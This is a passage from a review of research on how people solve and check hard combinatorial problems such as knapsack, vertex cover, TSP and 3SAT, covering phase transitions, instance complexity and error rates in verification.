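Murawski and Bossaerts used the second attempts to find out whether people knew when they had succeeded. Somebody who knows that a load is the best can submit it again. Of the people who found the best load on their first attempt at an instance, 31.2 per cent didn't find it on the second. Murawski and Bossaerts infer that participants mostly did not know they had found it.

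The word "mostly" overstates the result, because the other 68.8 per cent did find the best load again. But they may not have known it was the best. Someone who packs the same way twice will often end up with the same load, especially on an easy instance. Based on the spread of success rates across instances and people, roughly half of those who succeeded once would have succeeded again even if they had carried nothing over from their first attempt. The actual figure was higher, so they probably did carry something over. That could equally have been a firm belief that the load was the best or a memory of a load that had done well.

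The 31.2 per cent are just as hard to interpret. Some may have been sure of their load and then forgotten what was in it, since the items were just squares that differed in size, shade and the numbers on them. Others may have wanted to try something new, as a load 3 per cent below the best cost them only about 12 cents. The second explanation partly supports Murawski and Bossaerts, because someone certain of having the best load would have had little reason to look for another.

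A simpler way to find out is to ask people, after each attempt, how sure they are that no better load exists. Murawski and Bossaerts report no such ratings, but psychologists have long used them to study what people know about their own problem solving. In *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, people tried to work out how magic tricks were done. They were more confident and more often right when the answer came to them as an insight. But among those insight answers, a person's confidence didn't predict which ones were right. Confidence was a better guide for answers that came without insight. So a knapsack packer's certainty might not have been a reliable sign that the load was the best possible.

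The way people stopped is better evidence than the repeat rate. Participants were supposed to press the space bar when they thought they had the best load. They nearly always pressed it before time ran out, after 172 seconds on average, and in well over half of the attempts they were wrong. Some of them were presumably giving up. But the time spent on an attempt was not significantly related to whether people found the best load. If they could recognise it, they would have stopped when they reached it, and successful attempts should have tended to be shorter.

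People also kept searching long after they had stopped making progress. The average gain per step soon fell to zero, and they spent most of their time searching after that. Murawski and Bossaerts see this as a problem for economic theory, which predicts that people stop once further effort is no longer worthwhile. Their persistence is less puzzling if they couldn't tell whether a better load remained. After trying 14 of more than a thousand loads, nobody could have ruled out the rest by elimination. Without a shorter argument that covered them all, even people who had found the best load could only guess that it was the best.

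### A goal that people can't recognise

Carruthers and colleagues argued in 2018 that this difficulty affects every experiment that asks people for the best answer to a hard problem. They start from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's influential 1972 account of problem solving, in which a person has a starting position, a set of permitted moves and a goal, and must be able to tell when they have reached the goal. Someone in a maze, for example, knows when they are out. The vertex cover problem has a clear starting position and clear moves, but someone who finds a cover of six vertices can't tell by looking at it whether a cover of five exists.

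According to this argument, people can't test whether a cover is the smallest, yet they do stop and hand in an answer, so they must be testing for something else. If so, they have unknowingly replaced the problem with another, probably easier one, and the experimenter is measuring how well they solve that problem.

The fact that someone stops searching is weak evidence that they had a different goal. Somebody looking for the cheapest flight may stop after half an hour because further searching seems unlikely to find a better price. They were still looking for the cheapest flight, and they may well know they haven't proved they found it. Carruthers and colleagues accept that some people simply give up, but they think a recognisable substitute goal is still likely to be involved.

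To test the idea, the researchers compared the optimization version of a problem with its search version, in which the solver has a definite target. They gave 96 students the same 25 graphs, with 10 to 45 vertices each, on a tablet. Half of the students solved vertex cover problems, presented as placing guards in an art gallery so that every corridor had a guard on at least one end. 24 of them had to use as few guards as possible. The other 24 had to use at most a stated number, or enter "NO" if they thought it couldn't be done. The stated number was always the fewest guards that would work.

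The other half of the students worked on the independent set problem, which is to find the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. The researchers presented it as finding the largest group of people who don't know one another. The vertices left out of a smallest vertex cover form a largest independent set. If the guards cover every corridor, no corridor joins two unguarded posts, so the unguarded posts form an independent set. In the graph from earlier with 13 vertices and a smallest cover of six, the largest independent set has seven. Again, 24 students looked for the largest group and 24 looked for a group of a stated size, which was always the largest possible.

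| Average per student | Fewest guards | At most *k* guards | Largest group | Group of at least *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found a best answer | 40.7% | 70.1% | 57.2% | 83.8% |
| Answer could not be improved by removing a guard or adding a person | 74% | 96% | 91% | 95% |
| Moves per graph | 20.8 | 31.3 | 16.7 | 21.2 |
| Undone moves per graph | 8.2 | 20.7 | 6.0 | 9.7 |

Students with a target found a best answer far more often on both problems, and they worked harder for it. On vertex cover they made half as many moves again and undid two and a half times as many. Without a target, the average gap was about 10 per cent on both problems. (For independent sets, the researchers calculated it from the size of the matching vertex cover.)

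These results show that a target helps, but not that the students without one were solving a different problem. The target gave the other students a recognisable goal, but it also gave them information about whether to continue. A student who has covered a graph with seven guards has good reason to continue if they know the target is six, but without a target they have to guess whether continuing is worthwhile, and may stop sooner for that reason alone. Carruthers and colleagues suggest that a definite number may also have made the task more engaging.

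Varying the target could help separate these explanations. Every target in the experiment was achievable, so "NO" was never the right answer. Carruthers and colleagues say they would like to try easier targets and impossible ones. If the target were one guard below the smallest cover, students would have to decide that no such cover existed, and proving that is as hard as proving that a cover is the smallest. They would probably lose much of their advantage, and some might keep searching for a long time. Outside a laboratory, the person who sets the target seldom knows the size of the best answer and so may set an impossible target.

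Carruthers and colleagues also tried to identify the substitute goal. They considered four candidates:

- any valid cover;
- a minimal cover, meaning one from which no guard can be removed;
- the best cover for each small region of the graph;
- a self-imposed target, which the solver makes stricter after a success and looser after a failure.

They rule out the self-imposed target, because students without a given target undid too few moves and found too few best answers. They think the minimal cover fits best, partly because students found minimal covers much more often than smallest ones. That comparison is weak evidence, because every smallest cover is also minimal, so people will find minimal covers at least as often as smallest ones whatever they are trying to do.

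The 74 per cent figure counts against this explanation. To see whether a cover is minimal, a person only has to check, for each guard, whether every corridor there has a guard at its other end. If the students had been aiming for a minimal cover, they should nearly always have found one, but a quarter of their covers contained a guard they could have removed. The students with a target left such a guard in only 4 per cent of covers, so people can easily do the check. The others may have settled for any valid cover or taken less care. The explanation works better for independent sets, where 91 per cent of the answers passed the equivalent test.

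### When local choices are enough

In a smaller, earlier experiment on paper, the same researchers gave 14 students 24 drawings of vertex cover problems with 8 to 28 vertices (Carruthers, Masson and Stege, 2012, *Human Performance on Hard Non-Euclidean Graph Problems*). The students' covers were on average roughly 4 to 10 per cent larger than the smallest possible, depending on the type of graph. The smallest covers had between 3 and 16 vertices, so one extra vertex on every graph would have produced an average gap of about 15 per cent. A fair number of the students' covers must therefore have been the smallest possible. These averages exclude the 12 per cent of answers that the researchers judged not to be valid covers.

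The 24 drawings showed six graphs in four layouts each. Some layouts were tidy and symmetrical, and some had crossing lines. The researchers expected tidy drawings without crossings to be easiest, but crossings made no clear difference and the students did better on the untidy drawings. Many said they had worked inwards from the outside, as people may do with the TSP. In this problem the outside has no special importance, because another drawing of the same graph can put different vertices there. The researchers suggest that tidy layouts make the outside easier to see, which may have encouraged this unhelpful habit, but with only 14 students this is a guess.

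The students did discover some useful rules. One applies when a corridor leads to a dead end, a guard post with no other corridors. One of the corridor's two ends needs a guard, and choosing the inner end is never a mistake, because a guard there watches this corridor and perhaps others too. Two of the six graphs had dead ends. On one, all 55 valid answers began with the inner end of such a corridor, though only 5 of the 21 posts were inner ends. On the other, where half of the posts were inner ends, 48 of the 51 valid answers began with one.

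A second rule applies to triangles of corridors, where at least two of the three corners need guards. If one corner has no other corridors, the other two are a safe choice. Students used this rule less consistently. On one graph, about half of the vertices were safe choices under this rule, and students began with one of them in 43 of 44 answers. On the largest graph, they did so no more often than chance would predict.

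Unlike the greedy rule, these two rules never prevent a person from reaching a best answer. They let a person be certain about part of an answer, and sometimes all of it, without considering the rest of the graph. A tree, which is a connected graph with no loops, always has dead ends. A person can place a guard at the inner end of one, cross out the corridors this guard watches, and repeat the step on what remains. The result is a smallest cover, and the person can know that it is. Whether someone can recognise a best answer therefore depends on the graph's structure and on whether they have the right argument.

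Tree-like structure also makes a related problem easier for people. In *The Computational Challenges of Means Selection Problems*, Reichman, Lieder and colleagues (2023) used the set cover problem, in which the solver has to achieve a list of goals with as few activities as possible, and one activity can serve several goals. They built 20 networks, each linking 24 activities to 24 goals. Each activity was linked to four goals and each goal to four activities, so the networks differed only in how the links were arranged. Each of the 655 online participants worked on one network.

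The researchers used a number called treewidth to measure how far each network was from being a tree. Treewidth is 1 for a tree and higher for more tangled networks, and it ranged from 5 to 14 across the 20 networks. In a tree-like network, the activity chosen for one group of goals has little effect on the choices for the others, so a person can make good decisions one part at a time. This is harder in a tangled network, where each choice affects many others. More than 90 per cent of participants found a best answer on the network with a treewidth of 5, but only about 30 per cent did at 14. Treewidth accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in success across the networks.

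Tangled networks also look messier when drawn, which could have been what made them difficult. So in another experiment, with 600 people, Reichman and colleagues replaced the drawing with a list of activities, each shown with the goals it served, such as "get in shape". People again did worse when treewidth was higher, and the relationship was slightly stronger than before. In a third experiment, 545 people had to achieve as many goals as possible with five activities. They also did worse on tangled networks, though the relationship was weaker.

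On these networks, participants could sometimes have known that their answer was the best. Each activity serves four goals, so five activities can achieve at most 20 of the 24, and an answer that achieves all 24 with six must be the best. When the best answer uses seven or more activities, this argument cannot show that it is the best. There is no sign that people relied on this argument. In the first experiment, the number of activities in the best answer had almost no relation to how often people found it.

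Participants also rated how difficult the task had been. If they had sensed when they were likely to be wrong, those with more tangled networks should have given higher ratings. Ratings tended to rise with treewidth in the first experiment and in the one with five activities, but neither relationship was statistically significant. People also didn't spend significantly longer on the more tangled networks. With only 20 networks, a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected, and each person saw just one network, so they had nothing to compare it with.

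## What makes one problem harder for a person than another of the same size

Sahni-*k* applies only to knapsacks, and treewidth measures only how tangled a network is. A more general measure compares what an instance requires with what is possible. It applies most directly to yes/no problems, such as whether any load within the weight limit reaches a target value. If the target is very low, almost any sensible load reaches it, and if it is very high, no load comes close. Computers and people both have the most trouble with targets in between.

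### From mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable

Computer scientists use "constrainedness" to mean how tight an instance's demands are. *Phase transition in the knapsack problem* (Yadav, Sardina and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with four items that weigh 2, 5, 8 and 4 and are worth 3, 2, 6 and 9. With a weight limit of 10 and a minimum value of 15, no combination of items meets both requirements, because the lightest combination worth at least 15 weighs 12. With a limit of 12 and a minimum value of 12, three of the 16 possible combinations do.

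To compare instances with different items, the researchers divided the weight limit by the total weight of all the items, and the target by their total value. They generated random instances with 20 to 50 items. As the target rose relative to the limit, the share of instances with a valid load fell abruptly from nearly all to nearly none. Two solvers that search in different ways both took longest near this threshold. With 50 items, the hardest instances had a weight limit of 40 to 52 per cent of the total weight and a target of 52 to 68 per cent of the total value.

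A solver can take shortcuts when a problem is far from the threshold. If there are many valid answers, it soon finds one. If the demands are much too tight, it can abandon partial answers early, ruling out many loads at once, because even a generous estimate of what the remaining items could add falls short of the target. Near the threshold, valid answers are rare or absent, but many partial answers look promising until they are almost complete, so the solver has to extend each of them a long way.

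For 3SAT, a short calculation shows roughly where the threshold lies. A clause fails only if all three of its conditions fail, so any given setting of the variables breaks a random clause one time in eight. With $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the expected number of settings that satisfy every clause is therefore $2^n(7/8)^m$. Five variables have 32 settings. On average, 8.4 of them satisfy a random formula with 10 clauses, 1.3 satisfy one with 24 clauses, and 0.3 satisfy one with 35. Yadav and colleagues give a general measure of constrainedness based on such counts:

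$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\log_2(\text{expected number of valid answers})}{\log_2(\text{number of possible answers})}.$$

This measure equals 1 when a random instance has one valid answer on average, and several problems have thresholds near 1. For the three formula lengths, it is 0.39, 0.92 and 1.35.

### Whether people struggle in the same place

In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (2022), Franco, Doroc and colleagues gave young adults yes/no versions of the TSP and 3SAT and compared the results with those of their earlier knapsack experiment.

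| | TSP | 3SAT | Knapsack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each instance | 20 cities | 5 variables | 6 items |
| Participants recruited | 23 | 24 | 20 |
| Instances per person | 72 | 64 | 72 |
| Time limit per instance | 40 seconds | 110 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Average accuracy | 85% | 87% | 83% |

In the TSP task, participants had to say whether any route was within a stated length. They could trace routes by clicking on the cities, and the screen showed the length. The 3SAT task showed clauses as light bulbs and variables as switches, and participants had to say whether any setting would light every bulb. They could flip switches only 20 times per formula, a limit meant to discourage trial and error. In the knapsack task, they could only look at the items and do the sums in their heads. The researchers used pilot tests to choose sizes and time limits that made the tasks neither too easy nor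 too hard, so the similar scores don't show that the three problems are equally hard for people.

Half of the instances were near the threshold, where "yes" and "no" were right equally often. A quarter had loose demands, so the answer was almost always "yes", and a quarter had tight demands, so it was almost always "no". Franco and colleagues say that typical-case complexity is high for instances near the threshold and low for those far from it. Typical-case complexity is the average difficulty of random instances with a given tightness, so you can work it out for an instance without solving it.

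Accuracy was lower near the threshold on all three problems. The researchers' estimates imply that the odds of a right answer there were about one-eighth as high for the TSP, one-fifth as high for 3SAT and one-quarter as high for the knapsack. Franco (2021), in *Computational complexity of decisions*, reports knapsack accuracy of 92 per cent on loose instances, 91 per cent on tight ones and 75 per cent near the threshold. People also spent about 5 seconds longer on TSP instances near the threshold and about 16 seconds longer on 3SAT ones, but the extra time didn't make up for the added difficulty.

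The overall scores overstate how good people are at these judgments. Someone who said "yes" to every loose demand and "no" to every tight one, and tossed a coin for the rest, would have scored about 75 per cent without solving anything. The score on knapsacks near the threshold is more informative. People got 75 per cent of those right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss, which shows real but limited skill.

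Among solvable instances, people did better when there were more valid answers. Each additional valid load raised the odds of a right answer by about 30 per cent, and each additional valid switch setting raised them by about 86 per cent. For the TSP, each doubling of the number of valid routes raised the odds by about 37 per cent. Unlike typical-case complexity, the number of valid answers describes a single instance. But it is zero for every unsolvable instance, so it can't distinguish between them.

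### How far the target is from the best answer

To compare all instances, solvable or not, Franco and colleagues use a measure called instance complexity. For the knapsack problem, it is the distance between the target and the value of the best load, divided by the sum of all the items' values:

$$IC = \frac{|\text{target} - \text{best value}|}{\text{sum of all values}}.$$

The name is misleading, because a smaller number means a harder instance. In the three-item knapsack from earlier, the values add up to 70 and the best load is worth 40. A target of 45 gives 5/70, or 0.071. A target of 60 gives 20/70, or 0.286, so it should be easier to judge than the first, although the right answer to both is "no".

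For the TSP, the measure is the gap between the length limit and the shortest route's length, divided by the square root of the product of the map's area and the number of cities. For 3SAT, it is the smallest number of clauses that any setting of the variables leaves unsatisfied, divided by the number of variables.

Instance complexity accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in accuracy between TSP instances, 47 per cent between knapsack instances and 17 per cent between 3SAT instances. (These figures are for the average score on each instance. A single person's answer is harder to predict.)

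The high figure for the TSP probably reflects how people draw routes. The map was a square with sides of 1,000 units, and the shortest route was typically about 3,800 units long. The loose limit was about 16 per cent above that length and the tight limit about 16 per cent below it. People's routes through 20 points are usually at most about 10 per cent longer than the shortest, so an ordinary attempt will meet the loose limit and miss the tight one by a wide margin. Near the threshold, a route may be slightly too long either because no route is short enough or because the person drew a slightly poor one.

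The 3SAT figure is low partly because of how the measure works. In a solvable formula, some setting satisfies every clause, so instance complexity is 0 whether the formula has one valid setting or twenty. The measure therefore mostly separates solvable formulas from unsolvable ones. People's odds of a right answer were about a quarter as high on solvable formulas as on unsolvable ones, and Franco and colleagues warn that the effect of instance complexity in 3SAT may simply reflect this difference. On the other two problems, accuracy didn't differ significantly between solvable and unsolvable instances.

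People may have done worse on solvable formulas because they answered "no" whenever they failed to find a valid setting. Near the threshold, a solvable formula has on average only two or three valid settings out of 32, so it is easy to miss them all. Answering this way gives the right answer on unsolvable formulas, but doesn't prove that no valid setting exists.

### Why good answers leave the hardest judgments

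None of these participants judged somebody else's answer, but the results allow an inference about people who do. Checking whether a better load exists means answering a yes/no question whose target is just above the value of the load on offer. In the three-item knapsack, someone shown A, worth 30, has to decide whether any load is worth at least 31. The best load is worth 40, so instance complexity is 9/70, or 0.129. Someone shown B and C, together worth 40, has to decide whether any load is worth at least 41, so instance complexity is 1/70, or 0.014.

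The closer a proposed answer is to the best one, the harder it should be for a person to tell whether a slightly better one exists. If that is right, the answers of a good solver, human or machine, are the hardest to check for possible improvements.

Franco's fitted curve for the unsolvable six-item knapsacks predicts that an average participant will correctly say "no" 99 per cent of the time when instance complexity is 0.286, and 81 per cent of the time when it is 0.071. As the target gets closer to the best value, the prediction falls towards 62 per cent, which is not much better than chance.

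Franco also recorded the same 20 people searching for the best load in 18 six-item instances, with a time limit of one minute. On average, they found it 83 per cent of the time. After each click, they had to judge whether a better load existed, and they paused longer when fewer better loads remained. Yadav and colleagues saw pauses lengthen near the threshold when 22 people packed ten-item knapsacks. Both results fit the inference but are weak evidence for it, because few better loads remain late in a search, when the obvious items are already in the knapsack and any further step takes more thought.

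The inference matters less when a small improvement isn't worth much, because someone who wrongly accepts a load 1 per cent below the best loses only that 1 per cent. Ruling out a large improvement is also easier than ruling out a small one. If the checker of B and C only needs to know whether some load is worth at least 50, instance complexity rises from 0.014 to 0.143, and a higher value means an easier problem.

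People who are better at judging whether an answer exists also seem to be better at finding one. In Franco's experiment, scores on the yes/no questions had a correlation of 0.67 with how often people found the best load, across 19 people. Including one person with a very low yes/no score reduces the correlation to 0.49. The figure is uncertain with so few people, but it suggests that someone who is poor at finding good loads may also be poor at judging whether a better one exists.

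### Saying "no" without trying everything

The participants didn't have time to try every possible answer. On unsolvable 3SAT formulas they made about 15 clicks, each changing one variable, so they saw at most about half of the 32 settings. On unsolvable TSP instances they made about 26 clicks, and a single route through 20 cities takes about 20. The six-item knapsacks had 64 possible loads, and participants had only 22 seconds after the target appeared to check them in their heads. People spent longer on unsolvable instances than on solvable ones, by about 7 seconds for the TSP and 35 seconds for 3SAT. Their answer of "no" was usually right, even though they left most of the possibilities untried.

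Franco and colleagues argue that people must be ruling out whole groups of answers at once. In 3SAT, for example, a person may notice a few clauses that can't all hold together, and so rule out many settings without trying them. The evidence is that instance complexity mattered even on unsolvable instances, where people were more accurate and searched less when the target was further out of reach. Someone who tried answers at random would find nothing on any of these instances, so they should search about equally long on all of them. Franco's earlier work makes a similar argument against the idea that people just follow the greedy rule. A person who packed greedily and said "no" whenever the load fell short of the target would be right on every unsolvable knapsack, but the participants were sometimes wrong.

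The three-item knapsack shows how a person can rule out a group of answers, and why this takes more work when the target is closer to the best value. To reach 60, a load could leave out at most 10 of the total value of 70. Every item is worth more than 10, so the load would need all three, which together weigh 16 and exceed the limit of 10. To reach 45, a load could leave out up to 25, so the person also has to consider dropping B or C. In either case the remaining two items weigh 11, which is still over the limit. With more items, lowering the target can add many more combinations to consider.

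However, people could produce the same pattern of results without ruling out any possible solutions. They might try an answer or two and judge from how close they came. If the best load they can find is worth 40, "no" is probably right for a target of 60, but for a target of 45 they may well have missed a better load. The TSP participants probably worked this way, since they had time for little more than one complete route. They also sometimes said "yes" to unsolvable instances, where the screen can't have shown them a route within the limit, so those answers must have been guesses or slips. In these experiments, a well-judged guess of "no" counts as correct, just like a "no" the person could have proved. The results therefore show that people can often tell when a target is out of reach, but not that they could justify the answer to someone else.

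Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024), in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, looked for signs in the brain that people find a "no" less certain. They scanned 20 people solving 56 of the six-item knapsack instances. Participants were right 78 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between solvable and unsolvable instances. Late in each attempt, the anterior insula, a region other studies link to uncertainty, was more active for instances near the threshold and for unsolvable ones. The researchers had expected it to respond to unsolvable instances, because a "no" is harder to confirm than a "yes".

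The scans also showed more activity in two brain networks when people were giving a wrong answer, although nobody had told them it was wrong. They may have had some sense of their own errors. But the researchers point out that these regions are active in many kinds of thinking, and some of their other predictions failed. For instance, they didn't find the signs of difficulty they had expected in the region early in each attempt.

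### How far these measures reach

Typical-case complexity explains some of the apparent effect of Sahni-*k*. When Franco's participants looked for the best load, they did worse and took longer on instances with a higher *k*, but *k* no longer had a significant effect on how long they took once Franco controlled for typical-case complexity. Hong and Stauffer (2023), in *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, also found an effect of difficulty in two monkeys, which did worse at choosing combinations of juice rewards when the best combination took more computation to find.

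A separate branch of complexity theory ranks kinds of problem by how close to the best answer a fast method is guaranteed to get. Neither of Franco's measures ranks one kind against another. For points on a flat surface, fast methods can guarantee a route within any chosen percentage of the shortest. If the distances can be any numbers, guaranteeing a route within even one fixed percentage of the shortest is as hard as finding the shortest. In the 2022 experiment that included cities in misleading positions, Yadav and colleagues compared three kinds of problem and found that people's answers were further from the best on the kinds that are harder by this ranking. The misleading positions may account for part of that result.

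The instances in the yes/no experiments were also tiny, and the threshold is sharp only for large ones. The threshold's position depends on size too. Half of random 3SAT formulas are solvable at 4.8 clauses per variable when there are five variables, but at about 4.27 when there are very many. The researchers drew the numbers in their instances uniformly at random, and near the threshold they deliberately included some instances that were easy for a solver and some that were hard. In real problems, heavier items are often more valuable and customers cluster in towns, so the threshold may lie elsewhere and tightness may predict difficulty less well. Instance complexity doesn't depend on how an instance arose, but like Sahni-*k*, it doesn't help a person who doesn't already know the best answer.

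## Checking that an answer obeys every rule

Confirming that an answer obeys a list of rules is in principle much simpler than showing that no better answer exists. The checker doesn't need to know how anyone found the answer, but must check every rule without making a mistake.

### One rule at a time

Suppose someone proposes a setting for a 3SAT formula in which A and D are true and B and C are false. The first clause is "A is false, or B is true, or C is false". The checker finds that the first two conditions fail but the third holds, so the clause holds and the checker moves on. The next clause is "A is false, or B is true, or D is false". All three conditions fail, so the checker can reject the setting without reading further.

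An exam timetable can be checked the same way. If some students take both chemistry and biology, the two exams must not share a slot. The checker finds the two slots, compares them and goes on to the next pair. Some rules take longer to check. To confirm that the hall is never too full, the checker has to add up the candidates in each slot.

Checking a clause takes at most three lookups, so checking 1,000 clauses takes at most 3,000, and doubling the number of clauses doubles that limit. At five seconds a clause, a person would need about 83 minutes to check all 1,000. The number of rules can grow faster than the length of the answer. With 40 exams there are 780 pairs that might clash, and with 80 exams there are 3,160. The number of possible timetables grows much faster still. With ten slots, there are $10^{40}$ timetables for 40 exams and $10^{80}$ for 80.

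### What slips do to a long list

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. It can raise a false alarm, reporting a violation where there is none, or it can miss a violation, passing a rule that the answer breaks. A longer list of rules affects these two kinds of mistake very differently.

If the false-alarm rate is 0.5 per cent per rule, the probability that a correct answer to a problem with 1,000 rules passes without a false alarm is $0.995^{1000}$, or about 0.7 per cent. The checker should expect about five false alarms. But if an answer breaks exactly one rule, the chance of missing the violation is the miss rate for that rule, regardless of how many other rules there are.

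In 3SAT, the same kind of slip can produce both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose the checker misreads each condition 1.2 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A broken clause has three false conditions, and the checker will pass it after misreading any one of them as true, so the miss rate is $1-0.988^3$, or 3.6 per cent. The checker raises a false alarm only by misreading every true condition in a clause that holds. This rarely happens unless the clause has just one true condition, as about three sevenths of the clauses that hold in a random formula do, so the false-alarm rate is only about 0.5 per cent.

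| Number of clauses | False alarms to expect | Chance of no false alarm | Chance of missing a single broken clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 95% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 61% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |

False alarms take little work to correct, because the checker knows which five or so clauses to reread. After a miss, the checker doesn't know which clause to reread, so catching the error means repeating the whole list. If one of the suspicious clauses really is broken, rereading only those clauses raises the risk of accepting the bad answer from 3.6 to about 7 per cent, because the checker may clear the broken clause by mistake the second time.

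A slip rate of 1.2 per cent is near the low end of the usual range. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) puts the usual error rate for simple but non-trivial steps, such as writing or calculating, at 1 to 5 per cent. Totals are especially vulnerable because an error in any step carries into the final sum. At 2 per cent per addition, someone adding up 20 distances has about a one in three chance of making at least one mistake. A mistake is more likely to reverse the verdict when the route is close to the limit than when it is well within it.

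### How many known errors people find

No published experiment seems to have measured these rates directly by giving people finished 3SAT settings, timetables or similar answers with a known number of broken rules. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) uses similar problems, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and a puzzle about placing rooks, each with three to eight correct solutions. But its participants solve the puzzles and don't check anyone else's solutions. In many of the experiments described earlier, the computer did much of the checking, for instance by blocking loads that were too heavy. Some students in the experiment by Carruthers and colleagues handed in invalid covers on paper, but these don't reliably measure checking either, because those students may have given up.

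The closest task that has been studied is probably comparing two lists of data. In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (2011), Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues gave 38 students 20 paper sheets with 34 entries each and a computer file of the same 680 entries with errors added. Students who compared the two by eye left an average of 12.4 errors in the file. Those who retyped everything, with the computer highlighting any mismatch, left an average of 0.5. Seeing that two entries differed took no special knowledge, so the remaining errors were failures of attention. Johnson and colleagues don't report how many errors they added, so we can't calculate a miss rate.

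People miss many errors when they inspect spreadsheets. Panko reports that across nine experiments with over 1,000 participants in total, people found an average of 60 per cent of the errors. Single inspectors of computer code found only 20 to 40 per cent. In one spreadsheet study with experienced developers, fewer than 60 per cent caught even the simplest errors, and fewer than 10 per cent caught three of the 14 errors. Another study found that experience made people faster at inspecting spreadsheets but no better at finding errors.

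These rates are probably too pessimistic for a list of explicit rules. Someone inspecting a spreadsheet has to work out what each formula should be before they can spot an error, whereas a clause states exactly what must hold. The miss rate greatly affects how reliable the passed answers are. Suppose one answer in ten breaks a single rule. About 4 per cent of the answers that checkers pass will be faulty if they miss 40 per cent of violations, but only about 0.4 per cent if they miss 3.6 per cent.

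Another difference is that a spreadsheet inspector has to find every error, while a checker can reject an answer after finding one broken rule. If a checker misses 40 per cent of violations, and the misses are independent, they will accept an answer that breaks five rules only about 1 per cent of the time. The wrong answers most likely to be accepted are those that break the fewest rules.

Panko's finding that omissions in spreadsheets are particularly hard to notice probably does apply to checking answers to combinatorial problems. Someone who follows a route from stop to stop can confirm that every stop is a real customer and still not notice that one customer is missing. It is safer to go down the list of customers and look for each one on the route, because the checker can then see that a missing customer has no stop.

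### When violations are rare

Somebody who checks a good solver's work may go through thousands of rules without meeting a violation. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that their participants, who searched displays for a target, missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. The effect was larger in a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A single broken clause among 1,000 is a rate of 0.1 per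 cent, which is below even that lower threshold.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they would say they had seen one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every display whether they had been right, and checkers outside a laboratory seldom get such feedback.

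Other researchers put more weight on haste and inattention. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that many of these misses are hasty responses that people correct when given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

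How far the result applies to checking a list of rules depends on which explanation is right. Someone searching a cluttered image has to decide when to stop looking and how suspicious an object must be before they report it. Checking a list takes less judgement, because the list has a clear end and each clause either holds or doesn't. Greater caution about reporting should therefore do less harm here than in baggage screening. But a checker who has just passed 800 clauses in a row can easily get hasty or distracted and begin to skim. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that people searching for a letter T among Ls miss 5 to 10 per cent of clearly visible Ts, even when targets aren't rare.

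### Whether a second look helps

If misses were pure chance, two people who each did a full check and missed 3.6 per cent of violations would both miss only about one violation in 770. *Errors in visual search* reports that misses do seem to be almost completely random when a target is clearly visible. But when targets are hard to see, people tend to miss the same ones again.

Spreadsheet errors are more like the hard targets. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), sixty students looked for eight errors, first alone and then in groups of three. They found 63 per cent of the errors alone and 83 per cent in groups. If each student had had the same chance of finding each error, independently of the others, three students together should have found about 95 per cent. The shortfall suggests that some errors were hard for everyone. The groups only pooled the errors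 their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found alone.

Checkers may therefore do better to work separately. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People were also more accurate when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine information. Most rules in a combinatorial problem need only matching, which is a reason to expect people to check them more accurately than they check spreadsheets.

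### Proofs, where the rules are partly unwritten

A proof is a certificate too, but checking an ordinary mathematical proof takes more than matching entries. The reader must confirm that each line follows from earlier ones, even though the author usually leaves out some of the reasons. In *A summary of "Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs"*, a mathematics reading group notes that novice students in earlier studies often judged validity no better than chance.

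*Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) tracked the eye movements of undergraduates and research mathematicians as they judged short proofs. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features, while the mathematicians moved back and forth between lines more, as readers would if they were working out how one line follows from another. Even so, the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a short proof was valid.

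That disagreement doesn't have to mean that someone made a mistake. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians about one argument in undergraduate calculus. Opinions again divided, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, which suggests different standards more than carelessness. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found that 94 mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one but mostly agreed about typical proofs. Mathematicians also don't rely only on checking each line. The nine interviewed for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* described strategies that included trusting colleagues who had already read the proof.

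Little of this applies to 3SAT, where the rules are explicit and people can't apply different standards for whether a clause is true. It applies more to the claim that no better answer exists, because an argument for that claim is a proof.

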